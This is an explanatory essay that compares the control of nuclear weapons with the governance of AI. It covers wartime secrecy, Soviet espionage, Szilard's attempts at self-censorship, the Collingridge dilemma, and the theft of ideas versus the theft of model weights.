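# Nuclear Weapons and AI Compared: Controlling a Dual-Use Technology After It Has Been Developed

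## The atomic bomb, artificial intelligence and control after invention

Nuclear technology and artificial intelligence (AI) are both dual-use technologies, meaning that each has beneficial civilian uses and seriously harmful or military ones. Nuclear fission generates electricity, and it was also used to destroy two Japanese cities in August 1945. An AI model that helps chemists find drugs can also be used to find poisons. People who worry about such misuse often look to the history of the atomic bomb, because few powerful technologies have such a full record of attempts to control them after their invention. Governments tried to keep the technology secret and to monopolize the world's uranium, and eventually signed treaties that provided for inspections. Some of the scientists who had developed the bomb campaigned for limits on it. How useful this history is for AI depends on why each attempt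 worked or failed at the time.

### The bomb, 1938 to 1968

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons. If the neutrons from each fission split more than one further nucleus, the result is a chain reaction that grows exponentially. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) writes that a bomb needs more than 20 orders of magnitude of this growth to get from one split nucleus to a useful share of the material. The idea occurred independently to Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer within about a week of hearing about fission.

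A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium, which was hard to get. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form used in a uranium bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so raising the share of uranium-235, called enrichment, took slow physical sorting on an industrial scale in the 1940s. To make plutonium, engineers run natural uranium through a reactor, which turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium. Chemists can then extract the plutonium because it is a different element.

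According to Ord, all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build an atomic bomb, but only the United States committed itself on the scale required. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, pursued uranium and plutonium bombs in parallel and finished the first of each within three days of each other. After a test in New Mexico in July 1945, American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. The two bombs killed well over 100,000 people.

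The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The time that the first developer of a technology stays ahead before a rival can match it is called lead time. Britain, France and China followed with their own tests between 1952 and 1964. Policy to stop more countries or groups from acquiring a weapon or capability is called nonproliferation. Under the Nonproliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

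### AI models, weights and chips

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. Training sets the weights. For a language model, the training software has the model predict the next word or fragment in a stretch of text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct one more likely. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Later rounds of training reward the model for useful answers, or for solving problems whose solutions a computer can check. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, which is one reason they learn what a model can do, including harmful things, largely by testing it after training.

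All this arithmetic needs specialised chips, and a large training run occupies tens of thousands of them for weeks or months. The computing power they supply is known as compute. Running a finished model also takes chips, though one copy needs far fewer than training did. Whoever has the weights can copy them to other machines and run the model there, so a thief who steals them can run as many copies as the available chips allow. The history of the bomb has no close counterpart to this, because a stolen warhead can't be copied. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

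Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. In late 2026 they write and repair software, prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, and often finish computer tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A few American companies own the strongest models, and Chinese companies publish open-weight models that are some months behind. OpenAI's ChatGPT gained a million users within days of its release in 2022 and 100 million within months (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). More than a billion people now use AI.

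### Dual use and the senses of control

Banning a dual-use technology would mean losing its good uses, so controlling it depends on how cleanly those can be separated from the bad ones. Klyman and Piliero think that this separation is clear for nuclear technology but not for AI. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium and without anyone extracting plutonium from its spent fuel. They write that the United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries on roughly these terms, under which the partner receives fuel and agrees not to enrich any. An AI model has no comparable peaceful mode, because the system that speeds up a firm's mass emails will write disinformation just as quickly.

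Civilian and military nuclear technology overlap somewhat. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel for use in civilian reactors, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it to bomb grade. But an inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and no comparable measurement of an AI model's weights can separate the chemistry used to make medicines from the chemistry used to make poisons.

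Control here means limiting who has a technology, what people use it for, or how much damage it can do. Refusing to sell a country centrifuges or chips limits who has the technology. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 limits use by forbidding states to station nuclear weapons in orbit, without requiring them to give up the weapons. Capping the number of warheads limits damage, as does fixing a security flaw in a hospital's software before an attacker uses an AI model to find it.

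Some kinds of control over AI can remain after others are lost. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer decide who has them, but a government can still punish particular uses and pay for defences. Klyman and Piliero base their recommendations on this distinction. They expect attempts to contain AI software to fail and would rather have governments agree on conduct. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping did this in 2015 when they pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, though neither side gave up the ability to do so. People who say nobody can control AI usually mean that nobody can control who has it. Even if they are right, governments may still be able to control how it is used and limit the damage it does.

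### The Collingridge dilemma

Control is also hard to time, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by the critic Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012), because nobody knows enough about the harmful effects to justify intervening. By the time those effects are plain, change has become slow and expensive. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects show only as firms build a technology into products, sell them widely, and work them into the economy and daily life, which also makes the technology more expensive to change.

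The bomb fits this pattern only in part. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before Hiroshima. According to Ord, he kept the idea to himself because he saw its military use. The early physicists had warning of what a bomb would do, but they were unsure whether anyone could build one, since many thought the industrial scale impossible, and their countries were at war or about to be. Collingridge's account better fits the years after 1945, when everyone knew the effects and one government already had the plants, the material and a reason to keep both.

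With AI, the two difficulties may well arrive together. There are many specific warnings about AI but little agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI policy. Among the differences it lists from those works is the lack of any consensus on AI's risks like the one that followed Hiroshima. AI has not caused deaths on that scale. Meanwhile, companies, schools and armies are building it into their work, so change could become expensive well before any harm persuades most people that it is needed.

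Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma of control, most of which come down to making decisions that can be corrected later. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer many small units over a few huge ones, and to choose designs that tolerate mistakes. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than these remedies. Releasing an AI model's weights is much harder to correct than running the model on a company's own servers, because the company can withdraw a model it hosts but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

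### How common the comparison is

Bill Gates likened AI to nuclear technology as early as 2019, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* recalls. The comparison became common in 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside "pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat*). Since then people have used it to argue for opposite things. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an equivalent of the American regulator of nuclear power plants. A commission reporting to the US Congress recommended in 2024 "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach advanced AI first, and in February 2025 the US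 energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) cites both examples in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in late September 2026, and calls the comparison "ubiquitous". Two weeks earlier, a candidate to succeed Guterres had asked for AI regulation on nuclear lines, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026), and had warned that a third world war would also involve AI, as Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) reported. In November, Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched a history of the bomb for reasons why people build what they fear. On 4 December, Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) presented the Manhattan Project as a warning to AI developers.

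### How an argument from analogy works

A historical analogy is an argument that because a past case and a present one share some feature, they will share an outcome or a remedy. In the general form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the source case resembles the target case in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target case has that feature too, or one like it. Here nuclear weapons are the source case and AI is the target case.

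The conclusion never follows with certainty, and piling up resemblances does not necessarily strengthen it. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour are commonly found in groups, and it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to gather in groups on that account. Nuclear weapons and AI likewise share a long list of traits, among them scientific origins, rivalry between great powers and worried inventors, and the length of the list proves nothing about any particular remedy. Three questions do most of the work:

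1. Did the shared feature cause the nuclear outcome?
2. Does AI have that feature?
3. Does some difference between the two cancel the inference?

These follow conditions that philosophers of science have proposed. In 1966, Mary Hesse required a causal link in the source case between the known similarities and the feature that the argument carries over to the target. In 2010, Paul Bartha required some clear connection in the source case and reason to think the same connection could hold in the target.

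The encyclopedia considers Hesse's causal requirement too strict and offers a good counterexample. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning as well. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth. But Franklin could test his guess, and he called for the experiment. Nobody can test the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI this way, because the atomic bomb was first developed only once, and that history can't be rerun with AI in its place. Without a repeatable trial, most of the evidence a historical analogy can have is an account of what caused what.

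Which differences are essential to an analogy depends on what the argument is for. The encyclopedia makes this point in reply to Hesse, who considered the analogy between heat and the flow of a fluid. She judged that it failed once physicists learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved, since conservation was central to the theory of fluids. In the case of computer chips, the fact that they are not radioactive matters a great deal to a plan for detecting hidden ones but is irrelevant to an argument about what they cost.

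Analogies also differ in how much they are meant to prove. One used to make a prediction must fit more closely than one meant only to show that an idea deserves a serious look. Ord uses the bomb for the second purpose, as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land".

### Governments built the bomb and companies build AI

The fact that only governments built the bomb does not by itself show that only governments will build the most powerful AI. That conclusion requires AI to share whatever feature kept private builders away from the bomb. Military importance is the obvious candidate, and AI has it. But private inventors and firms built the aeroplane, which also mattered to armies, so military importance does not explain why private builders stayed away from the bomb.

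A better explanation, and a plausible one, is that the bomb cost more than any private investor would spend on something only a state could buy. Scientists in several countries had the basic ideas by 1939 or soon after, and according to Ord, their programmes differed largely in political commitment. Japan's grew to about 100 researchers, while the Soviet one had about 20 scientists when it restarted in 1943. An August 1939 letter from Albert Einstein and Szilard won President Roosevelt's support, but even the American effort sat for years in a badly run and poorly funded committee, until British results reached people who would press the case in Washington. Companies took part, including DuPont, which built and ran the reactors that made the plutonium, but they worked on the government's orders and with its money.

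So the answer to the first question is yes, but the argument fails on the second. AI is also expensive, but it has customers, and investors fund it because they hope it will gain more. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 firms built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two. Companies still lead in late 2026. This undermines the argument for the conclusion but doesn't prove that governments will stay out. A state could still take over the leading laboratories or start its own, as the American commission of 2024 wanted, but anyone who predicts that needs a reason other than the comparison with the bomb.

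How a government can control a technology depends on who builds it. In 1945 the United States government owned the bombs, the factories and the fissile material, so it could decide who had the technology by giving orders. A government that wants to direct an AI company has to work through laws, contracts and export rules, and the company can lobby or sue. Gibbons compares the heads of the AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Executives such as Altman, or Dario Amodei of Anthropic, make individual decisions that could eventually harm millions. The comparison is imperfect because a launch order kills people within the hour, whereas the harm from a released model comes later and through other people's choices, which leaves some time to intervene.

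AI also differs from the bomb in how it is financed. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, rejects the idea of AI as a second Manhattan Project for this reason, and describes today's dangerous technologies as running on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". The phrase is polemical, but Tooze also passes on a colleague's remark that is harder to dismiss, that the stock market would not have crashed if Washington had wound down the Manhattan Project. Halting AI development in 2026 would hit the savings of people who have never used a chatbot, and any government considering a halt has to take them into account.

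## Secrecy while the technology is being built

Secrecy is the earliest means of control, because the people who discover something can keep quiet about it before any government has a policy. A few physicists tried this with fission in 1939, on their own initiative. Governments took over during the war and guarded the work closely, but the Soviet Union still obtained many of the most important results. AI companies now keep secrets too, so it matters how long nuclear secrets lasted and what problems the secrecy caused.

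### Szilard's secret patent

In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on his chain reaction to keep the idea secret. Patents normally publish inventions, but British law let an inventor assign a weapons patent to the Crown, which could withhold it from publication. Szilard assigned his to the Admiralty, the navy's ministry, in 1936. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard warned the government of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs".

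Szilard's 1934 patent covered any reaction in which one neutron released more than one, though he did not know which element, if any, would do this. Ord calls it a patent on fission, but nobody knew of fission at the time. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, interprets the patent as a bid for official attention. A secret military patent had to pass before technical and security staff, who might then pay for research, but they didn't. In December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work, then cancelled the letter once he heard about fission. Grace also studied the episode at length for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), it is unclear whether Szilard wanted secrecy or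 military interest, and the patent achieved neither.

In 1935 Szilard had a more promising idea, which was for laboratories in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results with each other but not publish them. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they disliked secrecy in science and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which it was in the form he then imagined. Szilard expected this reaction, and wrote that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late. Collingridge described a similar dilemma 45 years later.

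### The vote of March 1939 and the Paris team

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Fermi to keep further work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, which he considered remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Fermi and Szilard both thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unproven possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

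By mid-March Szilard and Fermi had found, in separate experiments at Columbia University, that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction requires. German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. The physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day, and a few days later Szilard and Fermi met with the physicist Edward Teller to decide whether to hold them back. Fermi was opposed, but Szilard and Teller were in favour, and he accepted the majority's wish because "after all this is a democracy" and arranged a delay.

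Ord admires this vote as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. If each member of a group can publish alone, the person most optimistic about the consequences decides for everyone, even when most of the others think publication is a mistake. But the vote did not bind Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, because it had not taken part.

The Paris team had just published its own finding that fission releases neutrons, so Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the decisive figure, the average number of neutrons per fission. He also thought Joliot-Curie would have to agree to secrecy if the Americans kept silent, since they would see his results without showing him theirs.

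On 31 March Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, a rival team in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was involved in the plan. Weart judges that it nearly succeeded.

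Joliot-Curie answered in early April that he preferred to publish. He believed in open science and, like Fermi, thought a bomb was many years away if it was possible at all. His team needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. The team also doubted that every laboratory would keep to the pact, or that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands.

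Poor communication made these doubts worse. In a February letter, Szilard had said only that a cable might follow, and none came for weeks. Two days after that letter, Fermi wrote to Paris about his own fission experiments and didn't mention secrecy. To the French, the plan looked like the private venture of two refugees. An American news release had also wrongly credited the Washington team with the French discovery, which suggested that the French would lose their priority if they stayed silent.

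On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate prompted German scientists to write to two ministries and a British physicist to warn his government, and by the end of the month Germany had a secret nuclear project. MIRI reports that Grace concluded the paper caused several powers to start weapons programmes. Even a short delay in publishing might have made a difference, because scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September. A German team could have made the same measurement in those five months, although Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were working on it that spring.

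### American self-censorship

The United States was still neutral, and its physicists went on publishing. The government committee that followed Einstein's letter did nothing about secrecy. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He had also proposed extra pay for young physicists, whose careers would suffer most if they could not publish. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor, but Fermi's department head sided with Szilard. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper that suggested a way to produce plutonium.

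The graphite measurement is the best case for this secrecy. Later in 1940 German physicists measured graphite wrongly, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which came mainly from one plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord notes that Soviet physicists published accurate results on graphite in the *Physical Review* that same year, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed.

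A system for screening papers on fission began in June 1940, after two Berkeley physicists published the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors and offered to have a committee screen their fission papers. The committee released harmless papers and sent sensitive ones to a short list of readers, and Breit expected to publish these eventually under their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. When Berkeley chemists discovered plutonium that winter, they submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details remained unpublished until after the war, according to the journal *Inference*.

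Outsiders could see that scientists were withholding research. TIME reported that American scientific journals had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. According to Ord, Soviet physicists realised in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent scientists had vanished from the journals. The best-known case dates from 1942, according to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library. The physicist Georgy Flyorov searched for new work on fission, found that Britain, the United States and Germany had published nothing for two years, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

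Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard's most important contribution was this censorship campaign, rather than the patent or the Einstein letter. The physicists' voluntary system passed to a civilian agency and then, by 1943, to the army. The people who set it up expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war, but it became permanent.

### Soviet espionage

In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb programme, noted that his latest batch of stolen documents came to about 3,000 pages. Ord cites a later Soviet estimate of 10,000 typed pages in all.

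Soviet spying had its first big success in Britain. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible, and in September John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary, passed a summary to Soviet intelligence. The British had also sent the report to Washington, where the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The Soviet Union therefore had the findings at about the same time as American physicists, perhaps slightly earlier.

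General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had staff who read mail and listened to telephone calls. They caught no spies at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, as Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015). Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who worked in the British programme and then at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents detailed documents on the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at the laboratory, began passing secrets at 19. Historians identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, the engineer Oscar Seborer, more than 70 years after he worked there, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

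Most of these people spied out of conviction. Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money and had more success appealing to the good of the world. The Soviet Union was also an American ally until 1945, and Washington was officially giving it industrial information, so passing on more information may not have felt like treason.

The Soviet Union was slow to use the secrets it had obtained, however. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that the Soviet government did nothing with the British report at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Kurchatov saw the report only in the autumn of 1942. As late as May 1945, he and Beria were asking for just 400 more people for his laboratory. Stalin turned the work into a crash programme two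 weeks after Hiroshima.

The bombing had revealed that a bomb would work, a secret no spy could fully confirm. Ord considers this one of the most important secrets. A government that doesn't know whether a weapon is possible risks spending a fortune for nothing, and proof that someone else has built one removes that risk.

### How much time the spies saved

Most estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project fall between one and two years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range for Fuchs alone in November 1950, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Flyorov, who had reason to defend Soviet science, said "maybe one or two years at most" in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), and stressed that the Soviets still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium themselves. Wellerstein doubts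 that anyone can work out a figure, because Soviet scientists repeated all the work.

Ord's table of the dates of the first bombs helps in judging how large the saving was. The fusion bomb, or hydrogen bomb, is a later and far more powerful type.

| Country | First fission bomb | Years after the US | First fusion bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1953 (or 1955, by a stricter definition) |
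| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 |

If the usual estimate is right, the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb in 1950 or 1951 without spies, so perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six. Britain's experience also suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos with official permission, yet Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union.

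The main constraints on the Soviet programme were material and industrial plant. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, but the schedule slipped by two years, and trouble with the first plutonium-producing reactor shut it down for one of those years. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Soviet teams searching defeated Germany found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, and that Kurchatov estimated this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. The lower estimate of the time saved by all Soviet spying is also a year.

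Groves would not have called this a failure of secrecy. Wellerstein explains that the better-informed generals wanted to make the bomb slower and more expensive for other countries to get, and never expected to deny it to them forever.

### What secrecy cost

In the summer of 1942 Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would create unprecedented heat on Earth. He worried that it might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans and burn the planet. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that Nazi rule would be better than any chance of that happening. Further calculations convinced Teller and the others that such a reaction could not happen.

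The scientists who concluded in 1942 that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere were right, but Ord is uneasy about how they reached that answer. Because of wartime secrecy, no outside scientist reviewed their calculations, which therefore received less scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The people who checked them also wanted the project to succeed. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists predicted the yield of an American test known as Castle Bravo, and the explosion was three times as large because an ingredient they had treated as inert contributed energy. They had spent longer on their calculation than the 1942 group and knew more. Ord thinks that for a risk to everyone alive, the chance of a serious error should have been below 1%, and he doubts that the 1942 check met that standard.

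Secrecy ruled out publication, but Ord suggests that the project could still have set up one group to argue against going ahead and had another repeat the analysis independently, with both groups bound by the same secrecy.

Secrecy also narrowed the debate about what to do with the bomb. Roosevelt restricted nuclear policy to a small committee, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to discuss it. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) found that secrecy helped undermine support for attempts in the following years to put atomic energy under international authority. As Hatz summarises their argument, secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside an organisation and trust between countries that want to cooperate.

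Bush himself came to see the problem. In a September 1945 letter to President Truman, which Wellerstein quoted to Grace, he wrote that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. If both countries kept their research secret and spied on each other, he expected Russia to learn a good deal from American work and the United States to learn little from Russia's.

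Secrecy can also speed up a race when it hides the fact that a rival is behind. By 1943, American scientists feared that Germany might use radioactive material as a poison. They had almost no information, so they started theoretical work on such a weapon themselves, and stopped once they concluded that Germany was unlikely to try it. But openness can speed up a race when it reveals that a rival is close. Ord thinks that if Germany had known in 1942 how far the Americans had got, it would very likely have expanded its own programme instead of cutting it back.

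### Ord's argument about leaks and safety research

Ord uses this history against a particular plan for AI, in which a developer makes its systems as powerful as it can and leaves most of the work on safety until shortly before they reach general intelligence. The plan relies on a lead, because the developer has to stop and do the safety work while nobody overtakes it. His argument has four steps:

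1. Even with security as good as that of Los Alamos, key ideas reach rivals between about two months and two years after the breakthrough.
2. Rivals who have the ideas are only just behind.
3. The leader therefore has almost no time to spend on safety at the end.
4. So research on safety has to go on alongside the research that makes AI more powerful.

The British report supports the lower figure in step 1, since a summary reached Soviet intelligence in about two months. The upper figure, about two years, is a little too low. American physicists had the idea of a plutonium bomb by May 1940, and Soviet scientists learned of it in March 1943, nearly three years later. The delay is about two years only if counted from early 1941, when Berkeley chemists isolated plutonium.

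The nuclear case does not support step 2. The Soviet Union had the British findings in 1941 and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by October 1945, but it did not test a bomb until August 1949 because it lacked uranium, reactors and factories. A rival AI company that already has tens of thousands of suitable chips can try a leaked training method within weeks. A rival without the chips is closer to the Soviet Union's position in 1945. Step 2 is therefore more plausible for AI than it was for the bomb, but only among companies that already have enough chips.

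### Whether the Soviet case was exceptional

The obvious objection to step 1 is that only the Soviet Union spied so well. Germany and Japan seem to have learned little, and Britain and the United States hardly spied on the German programme until late in the war. Soviet intelligence had pre-war networks and well-placed sympathisers. One American student at Cambridge in the 1930s recalled a socialist society of several hundred members, about a quarter of whom belonged to communist cells. Ord accepts that the objection has some force, and he explicitly calls his view that spying will stay effective a guess.

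The objection is weaker than it looks. A lead disappears as soon as one capable rival learns the secret, so it doesn't matter that four others failed. AI companies also have weaknesses that Los Alamos did not. Their staff can resign and join a competitor, and many trained in a field that published nearly everything. Ord suggests that a belief in openness could lead some of them to leak secrets, as belief in communism did in the 1940s.

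AI companies have had secrets stolen. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year, while involved with companies in China, he had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them to a personal account. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

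### Stealing ideas and stealing weights

Neither of those thefts involved a frontier model's weights. Someone who steals an idea still has to do the work, as the Soviet scientists did, but stolen weights are a finished product. A single theft of weights could therefore have a larger effect than the history of the bomb suggests.

Soviet atomic espionage is also a poor guide to how likely the theft of a model's weights is. Nobody can memorize the weights, so a thief would have to copy a very large file. The 10,000 pages that reached Moscow would come to roughly 20 megabytes as plain text. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or about 50,000 times as much. A company can keep such a file on a few systems and limit how much data leaves them, but these measures wouldn't stop an engineer from describing a training method to an outsider.

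Model weights can still be stolen. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, described 38 kinds of attack on them and set out five levels of security. It judged that the highest level, meant to stop the most capable states, was not achievable at the time. A developer that wants to protect its lead has to defend both ideas and weights, and Ord's estimate of two months to two years applies only to ideas.

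A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The bomb had no equivalent, because nobody sold access to it.

### Independent discovery

Rivals also catch up by working things out for themselves. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1934, a year after Szilard. The idea of a plutonium bomb occurred to the Americans in May 1940, to the Germans in July and to the British early in 1941, all before anyone had isolated plutonium. The idea spread faster this way than through Soviet spies. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviet Union had a strong community of physicists who could have built a bomb without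 stolen information, though he thinks it would have taken them longer.

But rivals could not be relied on to rediscover what was kept secret. Soviet physicists concluded in 1940 that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they did not have, and they corrected the mistake only after learning through espionage in 1943 that the British and Americans were proceeding without it. The Germans never corrected their error about graphite. None of these steps was especially hard, but a team that had got one wrong had no reason to recheck it. Secrecy therefore protected the leader best when a rival had made a mistake without knowing it.

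With AI, independent discovery and copying are hard to tell apart. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, with a paper describing its training. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models. Whether or not DeepSeek had done so, o1 had already shown that the approach worked, much as the bombing of Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb could be built.

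### Secrecy and leads among AI companies

AI companies publish less than they used to. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, its training data and the compute used, and cited both competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay papers on generative AI that it considered strategic, for six months. The leading companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. (Open-weight developers do the opposite and publish the finished product.)

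These secrets cause some of the same problems as the wartime ones. When a company tests an unreleased model for dangerous abilities, the people judging the results usually work for an organisation that wants to release it, just as the physicists of 1942 worked for one that wanted a bomb. Companies can bring in outside evaluators under confidentiality agreements, which is close to what Ord thinks Los Alamos should have done. How much this helps depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see and whether they are allowed to publish their findings.

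Secrecy has not produced long leads, at least among released models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI. At that pace, five points is about four months of progress. Eight days after the release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly matched that score.

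Nobody trains a frontier model in eight days, so OpenAI cannot have matched Fable 5.2 by copying it after its release. The two companies had been working in parallel, with similar chips and probably many of the same ideas. The tie is only between publicly available models, and one company may be well ahead with a model it has not released. But if leads are close to this short, step 3 of Ord's argument holds even if no spy steals anything. A company that leaves its safety research until the end would have weeks or months to do it, unless its competitors agreed to wait.

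## Restricting knowledge and access once the technology exists

Once Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb would work, American officials had to decide which of the remaining secrets were worth protecting. They published an official account that left out the sensitive parts, and Congress passed a law that made nuclear information secret regardless of who discovered it. AI developers and governments face similar decisions with each new model, but they can also let people use a model without giving them a copy and later cut off that access, an option American officials did not have with nuclear secrets.

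### Feasibility as a secret

Ord points out that knowing whether a bomb was feasible, a single bit of information, was valuable because governments did not know even roughly what building one would take. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, privately calculated that a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235 might be enough, which is tens of thousands of times less than Perrin's figure.

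Ord compares the decision to start a bomb programme to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the winner gets the prize. Suppose a bomb is worth *V* to a government, and the programme costs *C* and has a probability *p* of succeeding. The programme is worth starting only if *p* × *V* is greater than *C*. If *p* is 10%, the bomb must be worth more than ten times what the programme costs. Once another country has exploded a bomb, *p* is much closer to 1, and the bomb only has to be worth a little more than the programme costs.

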